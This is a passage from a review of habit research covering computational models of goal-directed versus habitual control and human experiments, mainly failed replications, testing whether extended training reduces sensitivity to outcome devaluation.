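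Two human studies support the idea that repetition itself influences choice. In *Characterizing Human Habits in the Lab* (2024), people favoured responses they had made often before, regardless of reward, though reward had the larger effect. *Cognitive computational model reveals repetition bias in a sequential decision-making task* (2025) found a similar bias, which weakened goal-directed control as people repeated their actions.

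However, a tendency to repeat an action differs from insensitivity to devaluation. In *Investigating habits in humans with a symmetrical outcome-revaluation task* (2022), extra repetition made responses feel more automatic but didn't increase habitual responding. The rat evidence also fits the theory poorly, since the rats that probably pressed most in Hu and colleagues' study stayed sensitive to devaluation.

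### Paying for complicated behaviour

Moskovitz, Miller and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified Theory of Dual-Process Control*, started from a different problem: how an agent can learn behaviour that will also be useful in new tasks. They borrowed the principle of minimum description length from statistics, which favours the model that gives the shortest total description of the data, counting both the model and the data's departures from it. Here the data are the agent's own behaviour.

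The agent has two neural networks. The control policy, $\pi$, chooses the actions. The default policy, $\pi_0$, learns to imitate it, but training penalises the default for being complicated. Together they maximise

$$E[R] - \lambda\,[\,L(\pi_0) + L(\pi \mid \pi_0)\,]$$

where $E[R]$ is the expected reward, $L(\pi_0)$ is the length of a description of the default, $L(\pi \mid \pi_0)$ is the extra length needed to describe how the control policy departs from it, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of these penalties. To keep the default simple, the training method adds noise to its connections, which limits how much detail they can hold.

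The default becomes whatever the agent does most often. In one simulation, the agent moved through a small grid to a goal, which was in one corner on 90 per cent of episodes and in the opposite corner on the rest. A cue indicated the current goal. With both networks working, the agent followed the cue. When the experimenters removed the control network, the agent went to the more common corner regardless of the cue.

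Moskovitz and colleagues also simulated overtraining, with a task taken from Miller, Shenhav and Ludvig. The agent chose between a lever that half the time gave a reward of 1 and "leisure", which always gave 0.1. After 100 to 2,000 trials, the lever gave no reward for the remaining 750 trials. In the omission version, leisure now gave an extra reward of 1 half the time, so the agent lost reward by pressing the lever. In the version that Moskovitz and colleagues call contingency degradation, leisure still gave 0.1. Agents with longer initial training were slower to stop pressing the lever, and removing the default network reduced this effect.

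A simplified calculation shows why. If one ignores how the networks learn, the best policy for a single choice gives each action a probability proportional to

$$\pi_0(a)\,e^{\,r(a)/\lambda}$$

where $r(a)$ is what the action pays and $\lambda$ is the weight on departing from the default, which was 0.1 in these simulations. Take the version in which pressing now pays 0 and leisure pays 0.1. If the default has no preference, the best policy presses 27 per cent of the time. If long training has left a default that presses 95 per cent of the time, the best policy still presses 87 per cent of the time, because departing further would cost more than the extra reward is worth. The default then starts to imitate this new behaviour. Once it has fallen to 87 per cent as well, the best policy presses 72 per cent of the time, so the agent gives up the lever in gradual steps.

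The simulation provides only limited evidence about habits. The degradation version provides no free rewards to replace the ones from the lever, so it is closer to ordinary extinction. In both versions the agent keeps experiencing the new payoffs, so both test how quickly it relearns. Neither shows whether a trained agent would press the lever less after the reward lost its value elsewhere, before any new experience with the lever. To do that, the control network would need to represent which reward the lever produces, and nothing in this task requires it to learn that.

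### Chunks and predictive maps

Dezfouli and Balleine's theory of practised sequences combines habits with planning, whereas all the theories so far treat the two as competing. The animal chooses a whole sequence of actions for its outcome, then carries it out without evaluating each action. *On the Nature and Scope of Habits and Model-Free Control* (2021) gives the example of someone making tea, who puts a teabag in the pot, adds water and pours as if these were a single action.

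In *Actions, Action Sequences and Habits*, Dezfouli and Balleine (2013) used a task in which people made two choices in a row. If habits are chunks of actions, a habitual first choice should bring a habitual second choice with it, which need not happen if an arbiter settles each choice separately. People's choices and reaction times favoured chunking, but the delays in Garr and Delamater's most practised rats fit that account less well. A single overtrained lever press is also hard to explain by chunking. Pressing the lever and going to the tray would have to form one chunk, and it would still be unclear why the animal ignores the pellet's loss of value when it chooses that chunk.

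A different challenge to the two-controller picture comes from a representation that is neither a cache of values nor a full planner. Carvalho, Tomov and colleagues (2024), in *Predictive representations*, describe the successor representation, which stores how often the agent can expect to reach each future situation from the present one. It gives more weight to situations it will reach sooner. The agent calculates a value by multiplying these expectations by what each situation is currently worth:

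$$V(s) = \sum_{s'} M(s,s')\,R(s')$$

In the two-step task, pressing reliably leads to eating a pellet. If the pellet becomes worthless, the value of pressing immediately falls to 0, without any search. But if the rat finds that a full tray no longer gives it access to the pellet, its stored expectation for pressing stays out of date until it presses again. Such an agent would pass a devaluation test but fail a test that changes which events follow which.

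In 2017, Ida Momennejad and colleagues looked for this pattern in people. Participants learned that one starting picture led through a second picture to $10 and that another led to $1. The experimenters then swapped either the payoffs or the routes to them, showing only the later parts of each sequence. Participants then chose between the two starting pictures. Someone relying only on cached values would choose wrongly after either change, while someone who planned would adjust to both. People adjusted to both, but did better when the payoffs had changed, which suggests a mixture of planning and stored expectations.

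The successor representation weakens the argument that animals form habits to save computation, because it is nearly as quick to use as cached values and stays sensitive to devaluation. It takes more memory, since the agent has to store an expectation for every pair of situations, but that matters little in a box with one lever. If saving time were the only consideration, a rat could give up tree search and still stop pressing the lever for food that makes it ill.

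### Where the theories disagree

| Theory | Does it rely on a cost of computation? | Time pressure | Larger rewards | Changing environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daw and colleagues | Yes: errors from incomplete search | Earlier habit, if haste makes the search less accurate | No effect on who has control | Planner keeps control longer |
| Keramati and colleagues | Yes: reward lost while planning | Earlier habit | No effect if all rewards grow in proportion | Planner keeps control longer |
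| Miller, Shenhav and Ludvig | No | No direct effect | Matter only if they change what the animal repeats | Weaker habit only if the animal changes its response |
| Moskovitz and colleagues | Not as a scarce resource: simplicity helps with new tasks | No direct effect, though going against the default is slower | Easier to override the default | Default keeps only what is common across situations |

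The rate-correlation model also explains the shift without assuming that habits save computation. It attributes the loss of goal-directed control to what a rat experiences when it presses steadily. Moskovitz and colleagues say their penalty doesn't stand for a fixed limit on the brain. They argue that even an agent with plenty of capacity would benefit from a simple default, because the default would help it learn related tasks faster.

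Later experiments show that people fall back on practised responses under time pressure, but this finding does little to distinguish the theories. Keramati and colleagues' model predicts it most directly, but the head start in Zhang and colleagues' account produces the same result with a habit that contains no values.

Reward rate is more useful for comparing the accounts, because only Keramati and colleagues include it in their rule. In their model, a habit requires both long experience and frequent rewards. Hu and colleagues' first two experiments fit this prediction, since only rats that had earned many rewards at a high rate were insensitive to devaluation. But in their third experiment, devaluation had a larger effect on the richer lever. Garr and colleagues' moderately trained rats also contradict the prediction, because only those with scarce rewards were insensitive. The model fits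 better if rats that are seldom rewarded take longer to learn what the lever does, but that conflicts with its assumption that the planner has perfect knowledge.

An unexpected meal in the home cage made overtrained rats goal-directed again, although it didn't alter their experience with the lever. This is difficult to explain with any theory in which control depends only on what the animal has learned about its responses. Keramati and colleagues suggest a change to their model that might help, in which lost time should matter more to a hungry animal than to a full one. If so, a rat that has just eaten loses less by deliberating, even if it has pressed thousands of times. It is harder to explain the rats that had one session with a different type of pellet this way, because their surprise came before the day of the test. Daw and colleagues could say that the switch revealed a change in the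 task and made the old cached value less reliable.

Thrailkill and colleagues' results with tones are hard to explain on either the value-based or the repetition account. Rats stayed goal-directed when only half of the tones led to food, even though the overall rate of reward was the same as when every tone did. In Daw and colleagues' theory, inconsistent reward may keep the estimates uncertain for longer, but overtrained rats should have learned the probability of reward. Repetition alone doesn't explain the difference unless the two groups pressed at different rates.

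Some of the clearest tests of these theories have not been done. Keramati and colleagues point out that nobody had trained rats extensively with two levers that were available together and delivered the same food. They predict goal-directed control in this case because the two levers have equal value. The rate-correlation theory predicts a habit because the rat gets the same amount of the same food whichever lever it chooses. Daw and colleagues' theory is compatible with either outcome. Turner and Balleine's rats had two responses for one food and did become insensitive, but signals indicated which response to make, so the two responses were not equally good when the rats chose.

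Another test concerns rats that have to taste a devalued food again before they press less for it. In the standard explanation, which Keramati and colleagues share, tasting the food updates the value the planner uses for it. Daw and colleagues suggest that tasting instead reduces the uncertainty of the planner's estimates, so that the planner controls behavior rather than the cache. If they are right, rats without a working habit system should press less even without tasting the food again.

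The theories agree most about the effect of long training, although the data on it are the least consistent. In all four, more practice at the same response either makes an animal less sensitive to devaluation or leaves its sensitivity unchanged. None of them easily explains why Garr and colleagues' rats on the 45-second schedule became more sensitive with further training, or why the rats in the 2017 experiment were insensitive early and late in training but not in between. A planner that starts with no knowledge could account for the early insensitivity. To predict when a habit will replace the knowledge a rat acquires, the theories would then have to model how it learns what its lever produces and how long that takes on each schedule.

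## Attempts to produce habits in people by extended training

The main theories of habit are meant to apply to people as well as rats. If they are right, someone who has practised a response for long enough should keep making it even when they no longer want the reward. *A specific role for posterior dorsolateral striatum in human habit learning* (Tricomi, Balleine and O'Doherty, 2009) reported an experiment in which this seemed to happen. Psychologists have since repeated the experiment with much larger samples and tried other tasks. Longer training has not reliably made people less sensitive to devaluation on any of these tasks.

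### Pressing buttons for snacks

Tricomi and colleagues adapted the rat experiment for 32 people, who had eaten nothing for at least six hours and lay in a brain scanner. A screen showed a fractal (an abstract pattern) and a diagram of which button to press. One fractal and button earned M&Ms, another pair earned Fritos corn chips, and a third fractal signalled a rest. Participants could press as often as they liked and earned snacks on a random interval schedule with an average wait of 10 seconds. A picture of the snack appeared after a rewarded press, and a grey circle after any other. After leaving the scanner, participants ate the snacks they had earned.

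Half of them trained for two eight-minute sessions on one day. The rest trained for four sessions a day on three days, six times as much. Everyone then ate one of the two snacks until it was no longer pleasant and returned to the scanner for a three-minute extinction test. Both groups found the snack they had eaten less pleasant than before, by similar amounts.

People with one day of training slowed down for the devalued snack but not for the other one, while those with three days of training pressed about as fast for both. The groups differed significantly in their sensitivity to devaluation (p = 0.009). Tricomi and colleagues excluded one member of the three-day group as an outlier, which left 31 people in the main analysis, but the difference remained significant with that person included.

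The scans also showed that the rear of the right putamen responded more strongly to the appearance of the snack fractals towards the end of the three days than at the start. The putamen corresponds roughly to the rat's dorsolateral striatum, where one would expect a stimulus-response link to form. But the scans came from training, since the extinction test was too short to give usable data, and a direct comparison of the two groups did not reveal a difference in the putamen. The data therefore did not link the change in brain response to people's failure to slow down.

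The behavioural result was the first of its kind in people and came from two groups, one of 15 and one of 16.

### Avoiding shocks and noises

Much of the later evidence comes from five experiments that de Wit, Kindt and colleagues ran between 2011 and 2016 and reported in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (2018). If the true effect were as large as the one reported in 2009, 16 people in total would have given them an 80 per cent chance of detecting it. They aimed for at least 24 per group, enough to detect an effect about half that size.

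In the first two experiments, people worked to avoid something unpleasant. This kind of task looked promising because of an earlier study of people with obsessive-compulsive disorder. They performed as well as others after three training trials per signal, but after another 30 they made more unnecessary responses for a devalued outcome.

In the first experiment, 74 students wore electrodes on both wrists that could deliver electric shocks. A white rectangle on the left of the screen signalled a shock to the left wrist, which the student could cancel by pressing the left foot pedal within three-quarters of a second. The right side worked the same way, and a rectangle in the centre meant that no shock was coming. One group had 6 training trials and the other had 99. The experimenters then disconnected one wrist from its stimulator and told the student that this wrist would receive no more shocks.

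In the extinction test, responding fell by 74 per cent for the disconnected wrist and by 2 per cent for the other. Longer training did not reliably change this. De Wit and colleagues point out two weaknesses in the design. Six trials, only two for each signal, may not have been enough to learn the task properly. Everything to do with one wrist also happened on one side of the screen, so people could avoid mistakes by ignoring the disconnected wrist's side.

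The second experiment fixed both problems. Two fractals, always shown in the centre of the screen, signalled an unpleasant noise in the left or right ear. The 72 participants had 4, 48 or 96 training trials per fractal, with the longest training spread over two days, and the experimenters then removed one earphone. Of the five experiments, this one came closest to a statistically significant effect of training (p = 0.062). The group with 48 trials was less sensitive to devaluation than the group with 4, but the group with 96 was not. If practice gradually builds a habit, the group with 96 trials should have been the least sensitive.

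*Enhanced Avoidance Habits in Relation to History of Early-Life Stress* (Patterson, Craske and Knowlton, 2019) used a similar task with 189 students and a recording that resembled a scream. After either 120 or 600 trials in one session, the students took off one earphone. They then responded to 91 per cent of the warnings for the ear that still had an earphone and 19 per cent of those for the other ear.

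Patterson and colleagues classed anyone who made the unnecessary response even once as showing a habit. Five times as much training had almost no effect on the odds of this (p = 0.96), but the estimate is imprecise. Its standard error is compatible with anything from about half the odds to nearly double. The test could detect some differences between people, because students who reported more abuse or neglect in childhood were more likely to make the unnecessary response, and a second experiment with 112 students found the same. The amount of training varied only within a single visit, and Patterson and colleagues suggest that several sessions may be necessary.

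### The slips-of-action task

Deciding whether to avoid a shock on a disconnected wrist requires little thought. The slips-of-action task, which de Wit and colleagues used in their third experiment, makes goal-directed control harder by putting people under time pressure.

The 43 participants first learned by trial and error whether to press a left or right key for each of four logos. A correct press earned a point and a picture of a coin, and each logo had its own coin. Participants practised two of the logos over three days, 160 times each, and the other two only on the third day, 32 times each. Comparing heavily and lightly practised responses within each person removes the differences between people that can obscure a training effect.

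The experimenters then announced a stock market crash. Before each of four test blocks, a screen showed all four coins for ten seconds, with two crossed out. The coins' logos then appeared in quick succession, for one second each. Participants had to press for the coins that still had value and not for the crossed-out ones, which would now lose them points. They received no feedback, though they knew the computer was recording their score.

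Pressing for a crossed-out coin is a slip of action. To avoid one, a participant has to recall within about a second which coin the logo leads to and whether that coin is crossed out. The logo alone is enough to trigger a stimulus-response habit. If practice had strengthened the habits, people should have slipped more often on the logos they had practised 160 times.

People performed almost identically on both sets of logos. De Wit and colleagues calculated that the results were about four times as likely if training length had no influence on devaluation sensitivity as if it did (a Bayes factor of 4.04, usually considered moderate evidence). The comparison may still have been weak, because on the third day people were already as accurate on the new logos as on the old ones. De Wit and colleagues also wondered whether telling people that a coin was worthless encouraged them to think about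 their goals in a way that feeding them until they were full would not.

### Repeating the snack experiment

De Wit and colleagues' last two experiments followed the 2009 procedure closely, but outside a scanner. In New York, 64 people worked for M&Ms and Fritos. In Amsterdam, 51 people worked for M&Ms and salted popcorn, which they ate while watching a comedy show.

In New York, people trained for one day pressed about 1,900 times on average, and those trained for three days pressed about 8,600 times. In Amsterdam, the averages were about 2,100 and 11,400. In both cities, people pressed less for the snack they had just eaten their fill of, and the size of this reduction did not differ reliably between the one-day and three-day groups.

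If longer training produces a habit, people's pressing for the two snacks should differ less. In New York, pressing for the snack people still wanted rose between training and test, while pressing for the other fell. These changes differed by 0.66 presses per second after one day of training and 0.84 after three days. In Amsterdam the difference was about 1.4 in both groups. The Bayes factors against an effect of training length on sensitivity to the snacks' value were 3.96 and 3.71.

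The Amsterdam participants then took a faster test, in which each fractal appeared for less than a second and they had to press only for the snack they preferred. They pressed about 22 times for that snack and fewer than 3 times for the other, and the groups again did not reliably differ. Practice did seem to change how pressing felt, as the three-day group agreed more strongly that they had pressed "without having to consciously remember to", but the groups' overall scores for automaticity did not reliably differ. Garr and Delamater had found a similar split between automaticity and habit in rats.

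Another possible explanation for the 2009 result is that the three-day group kept pressing because they had forgotten that they were free to stop. Tricomi and colleagues told people only on the first day that they didn't have to keep pressing if they wanted no more of a snack. The one-day group therefore heard this on the day of the test, while the three-day group had last heard it two days earlier. De Wit and colleagues departed from this procedure by repeating the instruction every day. They thought the difference was probably minor, but they could not rule out this explanation with their own experiments.

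### Four laboratories and a return to the scanner

The three researchers who ran the 2009 experiment later joined a larger attempt to repeat it. *Determining the effects of training duration on the behavioral expression of habitual control* (Pool, Gera and colleagues, 2022) reports results from laboratories in Pasadena, Hamburg, Sydney and Tel Aviv. The laboratories preregistered their method and main analysis. They tested 327 people and analysed data from 306, using the same task and again comparing two training sessions with twelve. Each participant worked for a favourite sweet snack and a favourite savoury one.

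The Pasadena laboratory collected two sets of data. For the second, participants lay still on their backs while a speaker played recorded scanner noise, in case scanner conditions had contributed to the original effect. In all five data sets, people reduced their pressing more for the devalued snack. The amount of training did not reliably change this difference in any of them, with p-values between 0.24 and 0.66.

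Pool and colleagues then combined their data with earlier results from the same task, including those from 2009. Devaluation had an average effect of 0.54 standard deviations after moderate training and 0.41 after extensive training. The difference is in the direction that habit theories predict, but it could easily be due to chance (p = 0.23). These figures imply a 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference of about −0.08 to 0.34. Extensive training might have no effect, or it might remove more than half of people's sensitivity to devaluation. The data count against the complete loss of sensitivity that the 2009 result suggested, at least on average.

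The original experiment took place in a real scanner, and people who volunteer for a scan may differ from those who don't. *Characterizing habit learning in the human brain at the individual and group levels* (Gera, Bar Or et al., 2023) repeated it in a scanner with 123 people, about four times the original number. The study was a registered report, so the journal reviewed and accepted the plan before seeing any results. Devaluation clearly reduced pressing in both groups, and training length again had no detectable effect on the size of the reduction (p = 0.57).

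This makes the scanner a less likely explanation for the difference between the 2009 result and the later ones. A forgotten instruction is also a less likely explanation, because Gera and colleagues explained the task at the start of the first day, as Tricomi and colleagues had done. The groups in the Gera study were not perfectly comparable, since the people with short training pressed more slowly even before devaluation. But if three days of this training generally produced the loss of sensitivity reported in 2009, an experiment of this size should have found it.

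The brain result from Tricomi and colleagues' 2009 study did not hold up well either. Gera and colleagues predicted that the putamen would respond more strongly to the snack fractals after long training, but its average response fell. In the area around the 2009 peak, the response rose, but the rise just missed significance (p = 0.059). Responses seemed to be falling in the front of the putamen and rising in the rear, so the change that Tricomi and colleagues saw may be real. But even in that small area, the change was not detectably related to how sensitive each person was to devaluation, which suggests that practice can change how a brain area responds to a signal without turning the response into a habit.

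### What failed, and how much training people had

| Study | Task | People analysed | Shorter training | Longer training | Did longer training reduce sensitivity? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tricomi and colleagues | Snacks, in a scanner | 31 | 2 sessions | 12 sessions over 3 days | Yes (p = 0.009) |
| de Wit and colleagues | Shock avoidance | 74 | 6 trials | 99 trials | Not detectably (p = 0.19) |
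| de Wit and colleagues | Noise avoidance | 72 | 4 trials per signal | 48 or 96 trials per signal | Not reliably (p = 0.062) |
| de Wit and colleagues | Slips of action | 43 | 32 trials per logo | 160 trials per logo | Not detectably (p = 0.21) |
| de Wit and colleagues | Snacks, New York | 64 | About 1,900 presses | About 8,600 presses over 3 days | No (Bayes factor 3.96 against) |
| de Wit and colleagues | Snacks, Amsterdam | 51 | About 2,100 presses | About 11,400 presses over 3 days | No (Bayes factor 3.71 against) |
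| Patterson and colleagues | Noise avoidance | 189 | 120 trials | 600 trials | Not detectably (p = 0.96) |
| Pool and colleagues | Snacks, four laboratories | 306 | 2 sessions | 12 sessions over 3 days | Not detectably at any site (p = 0.24 to 0.66) |
| Gera and colleagues | Snacks, in a scanner | 123 | 2 sessions | 12 sessions over 3 days | Not detectably (p = 0.57) |

In every study in the table, people on average responded less for the devalued outcome than for the one that kept its value. The attempt to weaken that effect by training people for longer failed. The four repetitions of the snack task involved a total of 544 people, compared with 31 in the original, so the 2009 result was probably a false positive, a large overestimate, or dependent on an unidentified condition.

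The averages do not rule out habits in individuals. Many people in Pool and colleagues' study hardly changed their pressing after devaluation, however long they had trained, and an exploratory analysis suggested that training had an effect in people with low stress. Changing the reward or the test has not revealed an overall effect of training either. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues replaced the snacks with money and again found no difference between short and long training, and Molinero and colleagues could not detect habits with a contingency-degradation test.

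Whether three days is a lot of training depends on whether one counts presses or rewards. The people in New York pressed each button thousands of times, far more than Adams's rats pressed their lever, but they earned far fewer rewards. In the 2009 schedule, each eight-minute session contained about 320 seconds of work, enough for at most about 16 rewards of each snack on average. That comes to roughly 190 rewards for each response over three days, and about 32 over the shorter training. Adams's rats had earned 500 in their longer training and 100 in their shorter training. If habits depend on the number of rewards, as some of the rat experiments suggest, even the long-trained people had earned far fewer than the rats that had stopped responding to devaluation.

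The number of responses may also matter. Participants in the snack task learned two responses for two outcomes, which often keeps rats goal-directed. De Wit and colleagues suggest using a single response and outcome within a more demanding task, so that people have less attention for their goals.

Rats also train over weeks, in a box where they do little else. *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans* argues that laboratory training is too short and too concentrated to resemble how people acquire habits in daily life. That study and *Naturally disengaging control to reveal habits* report effects of extended training in people, using procedures quite different from the snack task.

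## Whether the human tests measured habits

Three days of practice at the snack task did not make people detectably less sensitive to devaluation than one day did. Many of them may have already formed a habit on the first day, leaving little for further practice to change. That would mean the task produces habits very easily. Alternatively, some people may have still wanted the snack they had just eaten and kept working for it on purpose, or the short training, clear instructions and unhurried test may have kept people thinking about what they were doing. In either of these cases, the task may not have measured habits at all.

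### Habits within a day

Pool and colleagues noticed that their averages hid large differences between people. For each person they calculated

$$(V_{\text{after}} - V_{\text{before}}) - (D_{\text{after}} - D_{\text{before}})$$

where $V$ and $D$ are presses per second for the valued and devalued snacks, before and after devaluation. Someone whose pressing changes equally for both snacks scores 0, and someone who cuts back mainly on the devalued one has a positive score. A statistical model that looks for hidden groups fitted the scores best with two. The larger group, 212 of the 306 people, had scores near 0, so the average devaluation effect came mostly from the other 94. The low scorers made up 68 per cent of the people with short training and 71 per cent of those with long training.

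Pool and colleagues suggest that most people were already habitual after the first day, possibly because the snacks came on an interval schedule. In the scanner study by Gera and colleagues, a similar analysis classed 55 per cent of the short-training group and 63 per cent of the long-training group as habitual.

But a low score doesn't necessarily mean a habit, because the model only groups similar scores. Gera and colleagues had to remove three people the model had classed as goal-directed even though they pressed much more for the devalued snack than for the other one. The model seems to have separated people whose pressing changed little from people whose pressing changed a lot, in either direction.

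Because the score is a simple difference, it also depends on how fast someone presses, so a slow presser can score near 0 even after stopping completely for the devalued snack. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues found slow pressers in their own data whom the model classed as insensitive even though they never pressed for the devalued outcome during the test.

*Distributed activity in the human posterior putamen distinguishes goal-directed from habitual control* (Johri, Kluen and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence for rapid habits. It analysed data from 144 healthy people and 55 psychiatric patients, who lay in a scanner and swiped a trackball left or right to collect gold and silver coins. The experimenters then announced that the piggy bank for one type of coin was full. To check that people had understood, they offered a grid of free coins and excluded anyone who picked fewer than eight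 of the type that still had value. In the extinction test, some people swiped almost only for the valued coin, while others divided their swipes about equally between the two types.

Activity in the left rear putamen during training predicted which pattern a healthy person would later show. The prediction was right about 63 per cent of the time, compared with about half the time for guessing. It also beat chance in a separate group of 36 healthy people and in the patients. Failed devaluation can't easily explain this, because everyone had shown that they preferred the valued coin.

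Memory is harder to rule out as an explanation. People who knew which swipe earned which coin were more likely to be goal-directed, and someone who has forgotten this may divide their swipes equally even if they want the right coin. The prediction still held after adjusting for differences in task performance, questionnaire scores and demographics. But Johri and colleagues gave everyone the same amount of training, so they couldn't test whether practice produced the pattern. They also used a ratio schedule and two responses with different outcomes, both of which tend to keep rats goal-directed.

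### The link with stress

Pool and colleagues also asked whether longer training affected only some people. Using questionnaires from 199 participants, they reduced 13 scales of stress, anxiety and impulsivity to four factors. The effect of training depended on one of these, affective stress, which combined anxiety, worry, discontent and isolation (p = 0.007). People low in affective stress became less sensitive to devaluation with longer training. People high in it seemed habitual after one day, and longer training made no detectable difference.

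Pool and colleagues thought this might explain the 2009 result, since people who volunteer for brain scans tend to be less anxious than those who volunteer for other experiments. But in that case Gera and colleagues' scanner study should have found an effect of training too. In their data, the link with affective stress ran in the same direction but just missed significance (p = 0.059). Vázquez-Millán and colleagues found no sign of this link in 105 students (p = 0.40), although their stress factor combined somewhat different scales. The original finding was exploratory, and at one site only about half the participants returned the questionnaires, a month after the experiment.

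Even a reliable link between stress and reduced sensitivity to devaluation wouldn't show that stress speeds up habit formation. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues describe an earlier study in which stressed people were less sensitive to devaluation after eating their fill of a food. When other researchers made the food taste bad instead, both stressed and unstressed people rejected it. Stress may have made the meal less effective at devaluing the food, without strengthening any habit.

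### A reward that kept its value

Vázquez-Millán and colleagues replaced the snacks with pictures of diamonds and gold bars that were worth money, to make the loss of value harder to ignore. They kept the reward schedule and the two lengths of training. Participants then saw a message announcing a crisis, after which one of the two outcomes would reduce their earnings. This gave them a clear reason to stop pressing for that outcome, while the other kept its value. Of 123 students, 107 passed a check that they knew which image went with which outcome.

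Longer training again made no detectable difference to devaluation sensitivity (p = 0.166). Before the experiment, Vázquez-Millán and colleagues had predicted a single, goal-directed group, but this time the clustering method put 71 people in the outcome-sensitive group and only 36 in the other. Most of the 36 also cut back more on the devalued outcome, though, and their average score was comparable to that of the sensitive groups in the earlier studies.

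After one day of training, 31 of 55 people were in the sensitive group, compared with 40 of 52 after three days (p = 0.041). If practice strengthened habits, one would expect the opposite. The result also counts against the idea that most people become habitual on the first day. The students with longer training may simply have understood the task better, but they also pressed faster, which makes a high score easier to get.

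People who rated the two outcomes as more different after the announcement also changed their pressing more. The rank correlation, which is 0 for no relation and 1 for a perfect one, was 0.32. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues also reanalysed the two older datasets, using the change in how pleasant people found the snacks. The correlation was 0.20 in Pool and colleagues' data and 0.28 in Gera and colleagues'. Changes in hunger showed no reliable relation to pressing in either dataset.

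These results suggest that some apparent habits were deliberate attempts to get something people still wanted. But the correlations are small. Squaring them shows that the ratings account for about 10 per cent of the variation in people's rankings in the money experiment, and about 4 and 8 per cent in the other two. A few ratings are a crude measure of what someone wants, so the true relation could be stronger. Inattentive people may also have both rated and pressed carelessly. Even the 36 low scorers, on average, liked the devalued outcome much less than the other one, so most of them had probably understood the announcement.

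The experiment changed both the reward and the method of devaluation, and it had no comparison group that ate until full. An announcement may prompt people to think about their goals in a way that a meal doesn't. In reply, Vázquez-Millán and colleagues point out that tasks in which longer training did strengthen habits also relied on instructions.

*Habits Need Time*, a 2025 preprint, has the same design and reanalyses and appears to be an earlier version of this study, so it shouldn't count as separate evidence. The 2026 paper argues against rapid habits on theoretical grounds. Habits are useful in stable situations, and an animal that formed them very quickly would often be stuck with responses that no longer worked. Even if one day of practice produced a habit, two more days should strengthen it, and a good test should detect the difference.

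This argument is somewhat circular. If a test is valid only when it shows an effect of training, no null result can count against the theory that training builds habits. Some rats also seem to have formed habits after only five sessions when the lever's appearance signalled that food was available.

Pool and colleagues acknowledge a related weakness in the snack task, where people lost almost nothing by pressing for an unwanted snack. They recommend charging for each response. In *Kicking the habit*, De Houwer, Tanaka and colleagues (2018) argue more generally that a test can identify a habit only if it changes the outcome that actually controls the behaviour. In three experiments modelled on earlier habit studies, they changed outcomes that the original researchers had not, and found that people knew about outcomes that could have been guiding their apparently habitual responses.

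### Whether people had the right kind of practice

To avoid the problem of devaluing a reward, Molinero and colleagues changed what earned it. In three preregistered experiments with 50, 57 and 147 students, participants responded to shapes on a screen to earn coins. Over three days, one shape appeared in 24 two-minute training blocks and another in 6. The experimenters then made coins more likely when participants did not respond.

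In the first experiment, responding fell from about 0.9 to 0.4 responses a second for both shapes. The data were about seven times as likely if training had no effect as if it made responding more persistent. An unplanned analysis of only the first test block suggested a possible effect of training (p = 0.062). Molinero and colleagues therefore planned this comparison in advance for the third experiment, which had nearly three times as many people, and found no significant effect (p = 0.38).

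Those who kept responding tended to still believe that responding produced coins. They were wrong about the new rule, but their behaviour fitted their expectations, so it was goal-directed, like that of people in a devaluation experiment who keep responding because they still want the snack.

These students had also earned many more rewards than the people in the snack experiments. At 0.9 responses a second, with a 60 per cent chance of a coin each time, 48 minutes of practice would bring in about 1,550 coins. The table compares this with some of the rat experiments.

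| Training | Approximate rewards for one response | Did responding still adjust? |
|---|---|---|
| Adams's rats, long training | 500 | No |
| Bouton's rats, no tone | 360 | No |
| Bouton's rats, 30-second tones | 1,054 | Yes |
| People in the snack task, long training | 190 | Yes, on average |
| Molinero and colleagues, heavily practised shape | 1,550 | Yes, on average |

A picture of coins probably matters less to a student than a pellet does to a hungry rat, so the reward totals aren't strictly comparable. Still, too few rewards can't fully explain the null results in people.

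The spacing of practice might matter more. Rats often train for weeks, while the students in Molinero and colleagues' study completed 20 of the 24 blocks for the heavily practised shape in one session. *Experimental habit formation using smartphone applications* describes an attempt to make training longer and closer to daily life. Extended training improved people's performance when they did two tasks at once, which suggests the response had become more automatic. But tests of devaluation and flexibility gave no conclusive evidence of a habit.

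Instructions may also have kept people goal-directed. Watson and colleagues point out that participants know they are in a psychology experiment and often learn that a new phase is about to begin. This knowledge may act like moving overtrained rats to a different box, which can make them goal-directed again. Molinero and colleagues also told their students at the start of each day that coins could arrive without a response, which helped prepare them for the test.

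More practice might even help people stay goal-directed. Watson and colleagues note that each rewarded trial can strengthen a person's knowledge of which reward the response produces, as well as any link between the stimulus and the response. People may also have formed habits that these tests missed, because the tests gave them plenty of time to suppress habitual responses.

### Strong habits or weak goal-directed control in psychiatric patients

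Psychiatric researchers have used devaluation tests to argue that people with obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) or addictions rely too much on habits. But a patient who keeps responding for a devalued outcome may instead have trouble using what they know about outcomes. The null results in healthy people make this explanation more plausible, because if practice doesn't change the score on a test, a poor score may not be a sign of strong habits. In Pérez and Dickinson's model, a stronger habit alone wouldn't reduce the effect of devaluation.

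In *Action-sequence learning, habits and automaticity in obsessive-compulsive disorder*, patients practised a task over 30 days. A reviewer of the paper raised the same possibility, that earlier devaluation results in OCD may have come from problems with goal-directed behaviour and not from enhanced habit learning.

Contingency tests are open to a similar dispute. Molinero and colleagues discuss an experiment by Vaghi and colleagues in which people with OCD understood how much their responses affected rewards, but responded more than healthy people when the link was weak. Vaghi and colleagues concluded that the patients' habits had become separated from their knowledge. Molinero and colleagues object that the extra responding occurred mainly when a response still made a reward more likely. If ΔP, the amount by which a response raises the chance of a reward, falls from 0.6 to 0.3 and responding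 has no downside, the best strategy is to keep responding as before. Extra responding when a response made a reward less likely would have been better evidence of a habit.

Some evidence does point to stronger habits. In the avoidance study that inspired de Wit and colleagues' first experiments, people with OCD differed from other participants only after further practice, as expected if they form habits more quickly. Johri and colleagues found that people with more obsessive-compulsive symptoms were more likely to divide their swipes between the two coins (p = 0.036), even though everyone had passed the check on devaluation. Activity in the putamen, which many researchers link to habits, also predicted this behaviour in psychiatric patients.

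However, the symptom scores did not explain the brain activity, and weak goal-directed control could also lead people to divide their swipes equally. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need a task in which longer practice reliably makes healthy people less sensitive to devaluation. They could then test whether patients show the same loss of sensitivity after less practice, or differ from healthy people before a habit has had time to form.

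## Human experiments that do find an effect of extended training

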